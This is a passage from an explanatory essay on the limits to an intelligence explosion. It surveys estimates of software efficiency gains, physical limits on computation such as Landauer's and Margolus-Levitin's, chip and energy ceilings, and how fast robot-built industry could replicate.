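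*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses a simpler method. It tracks the least computation anyone had needed to reach each level of ability, and finds that this fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The rates for individual levels run from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter on the full post took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author replied that the exact numbers deserve little confidence. The post gives an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

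Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computation. Training DistilBERT this way required BERT, though. Savings like this help developers match existing abilities, but they don't show that the best models could become much better with the same chips.

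Epoch's own guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, giving most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. The table shows how many years software would take to reach the ceiling if it kept improving at each of these rates.

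| Software gain per year | 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15 years | 28 years | 40 years |
| 6-fold | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 10-fold | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 20-fold | 5 | 8 | 12 |

Davidson and Houlden equate their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, but their yearly factor of ten includes growth in computing power. They assume that software contributed only half of that progress, so the same gain would equal 12 to 32 years of software progress alone.

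Even the shortest distance would be unusual by historical standards. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the total gain over nine years at about 20,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden say the lack of precedent for such large gains is a reason to doubt their estimate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM.

The ceiling is on training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute each model needs to run. Davidson and Houlden infer from Chinchilla that making training four times more efficient makes running a model two to four times more efficient. A gain of 11 OOMs in training could therefore mean as few as 5.5 OOMs more workers on the same chips, unless developers also found other ways to run models with less compute.

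### Gains that need bigger training runs

Part of the measured progress may not be available to a company with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models' algorithms aren't very different. Epoch largely accepts Millidge's argument that much of the gain came from better data, and suggests that much of the rest came from a few inventions that help more as training runs grow.

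One of these is the Transformer, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) compared with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Because the Transformer's advantage grew in this way, measured software progress can continue for years after an invention as companies use it in larger training runs. However, the experiments were tiny compared with current training runs, and applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

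Epoch's review *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that researchers also needed a lot of computing power to develop and test the biggest advances. It concludes that a software explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this at a leading company.

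### Neural networks and other programs

Even the best neural network can be far less efficient than the best program for the same task, as Ord also points out. Multiplication is one example. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, so it can take a trillion operations to write out the product of two long numbers, while a calculator program needs only a handful. The best program is therefore more efficient at this task by more than ten OOMs, and a better training method would do little to close the gap.

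Other tasks leave almost no room for better software. Sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18 million comparisons in the worst case, and standard programs already come close to that. A single ceiling on software improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, is therefore at best an average over very different tasks, and it depends on which tasks people care about.

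Davidson and Houlden include some of this extra room for improvement when they suggest that AI could write knowledge directly into programs instead of learning it. But most of the improvements they list are better ways to train a brain-like learner, and they don't model a radical change of method. So their ceiling is probably closer to the ceiling for neural networks than to the ceiling for all software. An intelligence explosion could level off at the ceiling for neural networks and start again years later if someone found a different kind of program that worked.

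The nearest thing to a known ceiling for all algorithms is purely theoretical. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), takes "Universal AI" as the end point of machine intelligence. In the standard version, an ideal agent considers every computable explanation of its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer can do this, because it would take unlimited computation. The theory describes the best use of experience, but gives no figure for how close a program on a given set of chips could come to it.

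### Running out of data first

Most of the possible gain over the brain comes from data, which someone has to produce. By Chinchilla's rule, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses needs 2 × 10¹⁵ data points. The rule minimizes training compute when data is plentiful, so a company that is short of data can't take full advantage of it. That would reduce the gain of 1 to 5 OOMs in the first row of the table.

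The brain is an encouraging example because it learns from far fewer data points than a language model does. But a learner that gets more from each example may need more computation. If so, a company could overcome a shortage of data only by using more computation than the ceiling estimate assumes.

Genewein and colleagues think that AI may get past a shortage of training data fairly smoothly by generating its own experience, in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a computer can check the result. A program can write and test a million pieces of code overnight, but a trial of whether a new drug prevents strokes over ten years has to run for ten years.

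Generating data also uses chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much ability as it has in recent years, but they concede this may be too optimistic if companies have to spend a lot of computation on generating good data. In the software loop, that computation has to come from the same fixed stock of chips that runs the AI researchers and their experiments.

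## What physics allows a computer to do

However good AI software becomes, it has to run on a physical machine. Physicists have worked out limits on how little heat a computer can give off and on how fast it can run with the energy it contains. The limits on heat matter far sooner than the limits on speed.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. Erasing one bit releases at least

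E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, roughly 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains where the heat comes from. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the exact state of a closed system now determines its exact state a moment ago. But the output of many computer operations doesn't determine the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The information about which pair it was can't vanish, so it ends up in something nobody tracks, usually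 the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Some critics object that the principle adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total disorder of a closed system never falls. Bennett largely accepts this. But this dependence on the second law makes the limit more secure, because a computer that beat the limit would also break the law.

Cooling a computer on Earth would save no energy overall. By the formula, each erasure at 3 kelvin would take a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the other 99 hundredths to pump the heat back up to room temperature. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat directly, but a radiator at 30 kelvin gets rid of only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 kelvin. Each erasure would produce a tenth as much heat, so the same radiator would support a thousandth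 as many erasures per second.

Davidson and colleagues convert Landauer's limit into FLOP per joule. At the limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8. They add a little for intermediate steps and assume ten erasures per FLOP, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that the chips of early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

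Their figure for existing chips is reasonable for low-precision work. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at about 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. On that trend, a 2026 chip would perform about 4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, or 8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations if those run twice as fast.

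Ten erasures per FLOP is more doubtful, because ordinary circuits discard most of their intermediate results. Ho and colleagues count at least 30 transistor switches in a 4-bit operation, and an 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many parts, or roughly 120 switches. If each switch erased a bit, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. They also estimate that holding a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, since random thermal motion would otherwise flip it too often. With both corrections, the limit is between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, only 3.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude above existing chips. They expect conventional silicon to stop improving before that, at around 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

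### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when information is destroyed, so a computer that never destroyed any could avoid it. A reversible computer destroys none, because each of its steps can be run backwards. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes one building block, the Toffoli gate. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Because the gate also outputs those two, no information is lost.

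Landauer doubted that this would be useful, because a computer that never erased anything would fill its memory with leftovers (Earley, 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*). Bennett solved this problem a decade later. The computer runs its program, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which clears the leftovers without erasing them. The simplest version takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results.

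With reversible logic, the laws of physics no longer require a computer to give off heat, but *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that this doesn't guarantee low heat. To get close to zero heat, the computer also has to run slowly, because the heat from each step is roughly proportional to the speed. A circuit running at a hundredth of its normal speed gives off a hundredth of the heat per step and takes a hundred times as long over each step, so it uses a ten-thousandth of the power. Ten thousand such circuits would therefore do a hundred times as much work as one fast circuit on the same power. But this requires building 10,000 circuits, and it doesn't speed up any single chain of reasoning.

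Actual savings have been modest. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) reports simulations in which reversible circuits based on ordinary transistors could use about a tenth of the usual energy, and calls it a common misunderstanding that they would use none. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that work below Landauer's limit at 4 kelvin but apparently don't scale to large sizes. He adds that conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them, where reversible logic doesn't help. According to *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, a computer with limited memory also has to erase old records eventually to make room for new ones.

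Errors are probably the hardest problem for reversible computing. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer in which collisions between perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table would carry out a calculation without using any energy. Bennett calculated that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. A computer can correct errors, but it then has to erase the information about what went wrong, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

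If one operation in a million went wrong and each correction erased a single bit, the minimum heat would be a million times lower than with one erasure per operation. Practical error correction could erase many more bits. Bennett wrote in 2011 that the study of how much heat error correction produces seemed to be in its infancy. So 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule isn't an absolute limit on computers, but nobody can say with confidence how far reversible machines could exceed it.

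### How quickly anything can change

A separate limit comes from quantum mechanics. In 1962, Hans Bremermann estimated that a system with energy E can change state at most E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Earley puts this limit at 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ changes a second for each kilogram of mass converted to energy by E = mc². Critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

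Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, put the idea on a firmer footing. They proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h/4E

to move from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it. A computer needs distinguishable states so that it can tell a 0 from a 1. In quantum mechanics, a state changes because its components oscillate at different frequencies, and higher energies mean higher frequencies. At best, a system can flip between two states 4E/h times a second, or pass through a long sequence of different states at half that rate. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore add at most 3 × 10³³ steps a second to a long calculation.

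The computer holds this joule while it works, much as a swinging pendulum holds its energy, and can in principle keep using it. The energy in Landauer's limit, by contrast, leaves the computer as heat and has to be continually replaced.

In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), Jordan disputes that the theorem sets a speed limit for computers. He describes theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed relative to their energy can become arbitrarily high as the calculation gets longer. He argues that a real speed limit also requires limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send signals. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point. The theorem about distinguishable states still holds, but converting it into a limit on operations per second requires further assumptions.

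Existing machines are far from the limit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), every logic gate in conventional electronics moves millions of electrons, which is a very wasteful way to change one bit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only highly constrained quantum states can run at exactly the maximum speed.

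### A laptop at the limit

Lloyd asked what these limits would mean for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass is available as energy for computing, then

E = mc² = 1 × (3.00 × 10⁸)² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

and the most operations it can perform in a second is

4E/h = 4 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

Lloyd's limit is four times Bremermann's because Lloyd counts the fastest possible bit flips. Dividing the same energy among more gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second, since a gate with half the energy runs at half the speed.

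Physics also limits memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a litre, this comes to about 10⁴² bits. The bound applies whatever the sphere contains, and most contents fall far short of it. Lloyd's laptop would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, which he estimates by treating its contents as pure radiation.

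Lloyd chose radiation because nearly all the energy of an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. To use all of that energy, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation. One litre would then hold 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, at a temperature of about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares this state to a thermonuclear explosion and says that the difficulty of containing it is enough to make the limit unlikely to be reached.

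The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

The plasma has another drawback: a calculation in which each step depends on the last would spend most of its time waiting for signals. Each bit would flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, so it could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the laptop. Making the laptop smaller would shorten the wait. If someone could keep compressing it, it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, because speed depends only on energy, but its memory would shrink to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, which equals Bekenstein's bound for that size. A signal could then travel around the black hole in about the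 time a bit takes to flip.

Lloyd estimates that this black hole would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could program it or read the answer from its radiation.

He also gives a figure for matter that stays solid. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

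### Heat and distance

Heat also limits how much a computer gains from being bigger. A cooling system can carry only so many watts through each square metre, so the power a computer can use grows with its surface area. Running pipes through the interior doesn't remove this limit, because the heat still has to cross the outer boundary. An irreversible computer gives off a minimum amount of heat per operation, so its total speed also grows only with its surface area. Earley concludes that in a large enough machine, only as much material as the outermost shell contains could compute, and the rest would have to sit idle or serve as memory.

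A reversible computer does better because it can fill its whole volume V with slow circuits. Each circuit's power use grows with the square of its speed, so a computer with surface area A can run its circuits at a speed proportional to √(A/V), and its total speed grows with √(AV). Making a computer ten times as wide, with 1,000 times the volume, would make an irreversible machine 100 times faster and a reversible one 316 times faster.

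Signals also take longer to cross a bigger computer. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. The table shows how long light takes to cross computers of different sizes. The last row is a shell around the Sun, just large enough to radiate the Sun's whole output at room temperature.

| Computer | Width | Time for light to cross | H100 clock cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
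| Lloyd's laptop | 10 cm | 0.3 nanoseconds | less than 1 |
| Large data centre | 1 km | 3 microseconds | 6,000 |
| Machine the size of the Earth | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 78 million |
| Shell around the Sun | 510 million km | 29 minutes | 3 trillion |

An Earth-sized computer could make about 24 decisions a second that drew on information from every part of it, which is still quick by human standards. A shell around the Sun could make only about two such decisions an hour. Each small region could think very quickly in the meantime, so the whole would probably behave more like a civilisation of separate minds than like one mind.

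Markov highlights a 1988 result on how much extra processors can help when signals between them travel at a limited speed. If a task takes T steps on one processor, a three-dimensional machine of any size needs a minimum number of steps roughly proportional to the fourth root of T. For a trillion-step task, that minimum is around a thousand steps, and many tasks need far more. He considers such limits much tighter than those based on energy and time alone, because communication already limits many parallel computations.

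### One star against one kilogram

Suppose a civilisation captured the Sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and spent it all on irreversible computing at Landauer's limit. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, it would get

3.8 × 10²⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s.

Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is nearly 50,000 times higher than the total for a computer powered by the Sun. The units differ, because Lloyd counts single logic steps and a FLOP takes many of them. But even at 100 steps per FLOP, the one-kilogram computer would be about 500 times faster. With the stricter assumptions about circuits and reliability, the Sun-powered computer's total would fall by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

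Energy would also limit the size of a computer long before gravity would. The physicist Roberts calculates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that about 10³⁷ graphics chips in one place would collapse into a black hole. He gives the power use of a server with eight H100s as 10 kilowatts. At that rate, 10³⁷ chips would need about 10⁴⁰ watts, the output of roughly 30 trillion Suns.

Reversible computers could exceed the 10⁴⁶ figure because they can perform more operations per joule. They would still have to spend energy correcting errors, remove heat, and use far more hardware to compensate for running slowly. None of these problems involves the quantum speed limit.

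### Whether such distant limits matter

Markov calls bounds like Lloyd's too loose to constrain practical computers, and Lloyd's own figures support this. Lloyd put the ultimate laptop 40 orders of magnitude above the computers of his time, or 250 years of progress at the pace of Moore's law, and thought it highly unlikely that the trend would hold that long.

Roberts asks whether an AI with 10³⁷ chips could do anything important that one with 10³⁶ could not, and notes that people do science without any graphics chips. He thinks physical limits matter to someone who imagines AI as a god with unlimited computing power, but probably don't matter in practice to someone who sees it as a technology, even a transformative one.

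This criticism is fair for the quantum bounds, but much less so for Landauer's limit. If the stricter estimates are right, irreversible chips can become about four orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before they reach that limit, which is close enough to affect how engineers design them this century.

The limits also rule out endless growth in computing power on any finite supply of energy, but they set no barrier near the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith's central estimate of its computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the same 20 watts would provide 600,000 times as much computation, and at the bottom of the stricter range it would still provide 600 times as much. These ratios don't measure what a machine could achieve with the extra computation.

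The physical limits barely constrain the speed of an intelligence explosion. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests, partly on the basis of physical limits, that self-improvement would be slow and laborious. A commenter replied that the post shows that limits exist but doesn't rule out a takeoff that lasts one second. For example, efficiency would have to double about 22 times to rise the 6.5 orders of magnitude to Landauer's limit. That would take almost 60 years at the historical rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, but less than two years at one a month.

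## Chips, factories and energy

Better software alone may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, if experiments need more chips, or if algorithms reach their limit, AI can keep improving only as fast as someone designs better chips, builds more of them and supplies the power. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from software alone, 75% if AI also does the research behind chips, and 90% if robots build the factories too. The last figure is high because doubling the number of robots doubles how fast they can build more. If robots also get easier to make, output more than doubles, unless raw materials become scarce faster than the machines improve.

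These odds leave out regulation and war, and they concern only whether progress speeds up, not how fast it is to begin with.

### The room left in silicon

Ho and colleagues arrived at their figure of about 200-fold by adding up the two main ways a chip turns electricity into heat. Transistors lose energy when they switch, and wires lose it when they charge up to carry a signal. For the wires,

energy per operation = C × L × N × V²

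where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires that one operation charges, and V is the voltage.

Smaller transistors allow shorter wires. An H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, and Ho and colleagues think 12.5 to 190 nanometres might be possible. They also think the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. Halving the voltage would save three quarters of the energy. Capacitance is less promising, since it hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

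Drawing random values from each range gives a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit work is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times what an H100 achieves. These estimates are uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and Ho and colleagues put the room for improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

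Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. If human researchers kept up that pace, chips would improve 200-fold and reach the central limit about 15 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. But a 200-fold improvement takes fewer than eight doublings, so if AI cut each doubling to six months, it would take only about four years.

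Energy isn't yet the main cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and uses roughly $3,000 of electricity over five years. Present technology would also allow enormous training runs if someone built the chips and power stations. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the efficiency limit of this technology, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, would perform about 10³⁵ operations, roughly ten billion times the computation that went into GPT-4.

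To beat the 200-fold limit, a new technology would have to break at least one of the assumptions behind it. Ho and colleagues assume that chips compute digitally, represent information as electric charge, lose the energy of each switching operation as heat, keep memory separate from logic, and contain no engineered nanomaterials. The alternatives include analogue circuits, signals carried by light or electron spin, reversible circuits, computing inside the memory itself, and wires made of carbon nanotubes.

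Computing inside memory could save energy, because fetching one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 30 times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation. It wouldn't reduce the energy used by the switches themselves, but reversible circuits could, by recovering energy that conventional circuits discard. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) considers reversible circuits because conventional transistor logic is "fast approaching practical limits". To use them, engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially so that signals arrive in sync.

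Davidson and colleagues assume that some such technology eventually reaches Landauer's limit, which gives about 6 OOMs of improvement, or about 4 under the stricter assumptions about circuits and reliability. Only the first 2.3 OOMs come from a detailed estimate of technology that engineers already know how to build on.

### How much energy AI could use

After that, more computation takes more energy. Davidson and colleagues get from AI's current power use to the Sun's whole output in three steps.

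The first step is to give AI a larger share of the electricity people already generate. Davidson and colleagues say that data centres use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10% to 20% of this, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. They think AI's share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.

That starting point was published in March 2025 and is probably too low for 2026. The computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while leading chips have become 40% more efficient each year, which together imply that AI's electricity use grows about 2.4-fold a year. Two years of that growth would put AI's share at roughly 0.6% to 1.7%. If this extrapolation is about right, the remaining room for growth is closer to 20-fold than 100-fold. At the same pace, AI would use up that room in three or four years. After that, its power supply could grow only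 as fast as the world built power stations.

The second step is to cover much of the Earth with solar panels, which Davidson and colleagues think could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by the physicist Damon Binder, implies a lower figure. In his design, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is about 330 times the 18 terawatts the world now uses. It is about 1,700 times current electricity use, which makes up about a fifth of energy use. Raising all energy use 3,000-fold would take more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the panels would also have to cover a large part of the oceans.

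The third step is to collect the Sun's entire output from space, which adds about 9 OOMs. Astronomers can measure this output, so the end point is very well known. If the estimate for the Earth is ten times too high, the step from the Earth to the Sun is ten times too low, and the total stays the same. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people often predict Dyson spheres, the structures that would collect this energy, but rarely work out how hard they would be to build.

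The gains from software, chips and energy multiply, so their OOMs are added. Davidson and colleagues' original totals were 13, 19, 24 and 33 OOMs. They later lowered their software estimate from 13 OOMs to 12, with a range of 9 to 15, which lowers every total by 1. The last column keeps their software estimate but uses 4 OOMs for chip technology and the lower energy figures above.

| Sources of progress | Original total (OOMs) | Revised total | With lower chip and energy figures |
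|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Both, plus chip production on Earth-based energy | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Both, plus chip production on all the Sun's energy | 33 | 32 | 30 |

The Sun's output is the best-supported number behind the table, followed by the sunlight that reaches the Earth and the first 200-fold improvement from better transistors. The software estimate is the least certain because it rests on a comparison with the brain and guesses about how far AI could surpass it. It is also the largest single term, and moving it to either end of its range changes the totals as much as all the corrections to Earth-based energy and chips combined.

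### How long the physical steps take

Forethought notes that factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay, although printing a large stock takes many months. Improving the printing process takes longer, because ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Building new chip factories takes years. Ord estimates that replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography altogether takes decades. Some of the research needed to replace it is basic materials science, which can take a very long time to produce useful results.

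Forethought thinks the loop could move faster than its slowest part, because AI would speed up the quick parts first and that progress could then shorten the slow ones. For instance, better chip designs could supply more computing power for designing the next factory. This is reasonable as long as the quick parts still have room to improve when the slow ones start to limit progress.

Other kinds of factory show how fast construction can be. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts most construction times at one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a typical factory in three to six months. However, chip factories need a lot of specialised equipment, which can take over a year to arrive.

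Electricity supply is slower to expand than most industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, the power supply would double in about four years and again in another two.

The shortages of memory chips and grid power in 2026 are a mild form of the same problem. A company can order a data centre much faster than anyone can build a memory factory or a power station, so at first extra spending mostly pushes up prices. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called computer memory a good indicator of what a "speed crunch" looks like. The shortages are good evidence that the supply of chips and power can't keep up with a sudden jump in demand today, but weaker evidence about an automated economy, because people still do nearly all of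 the building.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts three stages as machines take over physical production as well. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps using cameras and sensors to advise each of them in real time. This might produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Next, robots replace the workers. The network of robots and factories must be able to reproduce as a whole, but no single robot has to copy itself. For example, one factory can make motors while another makes the machines that make motors. In the last stage, atomic-scale machines do the building, which could be faster still because small things take less time to make.

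Forethought estimates that robots would initially double in number about once a year, given present physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. One of its arguments is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth. If all of this output went into new buildings and equipment, their total value would double in two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could reduce that to a year or less.

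The other argument starts with a robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. The cost of quickly building new factories raises the payback time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

Growth would speed up as robots got easier to make. Forethought guesses, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings and the first takes a year, each later doubling would take 79% as long as the one before, and the robots would be doubling every six weeks after a little over four years. If it takes five doublings, they would reach that pace after almost seven years.

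A rat population takes roughly six weeks to double in good conditions. Fruit flies can double in days, and Forethought treats days or weeks as a plausible shortest doubling time for robots. Industry has been much slower so far. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

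Fruit flies show that something with a brain can double its numbers in days, but they can't do industrial work or be programmed to build a chip factory. Epoch AI calls the comparison weak evidence for this reason. Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* object that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible replicator, so flies don't set an upper limit either. Forethought's cost curves can't be reliably extrapolated to such fast growth, because if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of robots, the doubling time would fall below a second before the Earth ran out of energy for them.

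### A calculation from American industry

Binder's estimate has a firmer basis. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, and making machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics. Binder combines these tables with data on the equipment each industry owns. He then assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, and calculates how fast the resulting economy could copy itself if it reinvested everything. He assumes no new technology beyond what automating the work requires. The table shows how the answer changes as he adds complications.

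| Assumptions, each added to those above | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run around the clock with robot workers | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| New equipment waits a month and new buildings wait six months before use | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

These growth rates apply to an economy that has already reorganised around heavy industry, with machinery at 17% of output instead of 1%. Growth would be slower during the transition from the present economy. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

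Even so, his figures are hard to reconcile with the view that physical production can only ever grow by a few percent a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research alone might not have that effect. This fits Forethought's estimate that the slow physical loop is more likely to accelerate than the fast software one.

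A commenter on Forethought's paper pointed out that solar panels could limit growth, since a factory that runs on them can't reproduce faster than its panels gather the energy to make new panels. Binder agrees that this matters with present technology. He finds that in an economy that runs on today's solar power, electricity generation takes 1.6 years to make back what went into it, far longer than any other industry.

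He then designs a system solely for fast reproduction. Its panels last one year instead of 25, so they need very little material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Once he includes the factories that make it and the delays in building them, it could double every 16 days. The design exists only on paper and relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. But it shows that panels now take a year to recover their energy because companies build them to stand outdoors for decades, not because of a law of nature.

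Raw materials would run short along the way. Binder's design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, which is two or three doublings from current world power, and would exhaust tin reserves at around 1,000 terawatts. He thinks producers could take iodine from seawater and design cells without caesium. Forethought also expects people to find substitutes. It thinks energy will be the final limit on Earth, because the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable if machines generated much more energy than Earth receives from the Sun.

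Some work may also resist automation. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This works only if most people can learn the task. Jones and Tonetti give a reason for more caution. In their study of past growth, the slowest-improving tasks are "weak links" that limit total output. When they froze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth fell sharply, even though the machines doing those tasks kept improving.

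No known economy has reinvested nearly everything it makes or grown at close to these rates. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because the models extend far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. A note on a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, says that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Governments could also forbid it, but Binder doubts a ban would hold, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than the rest.

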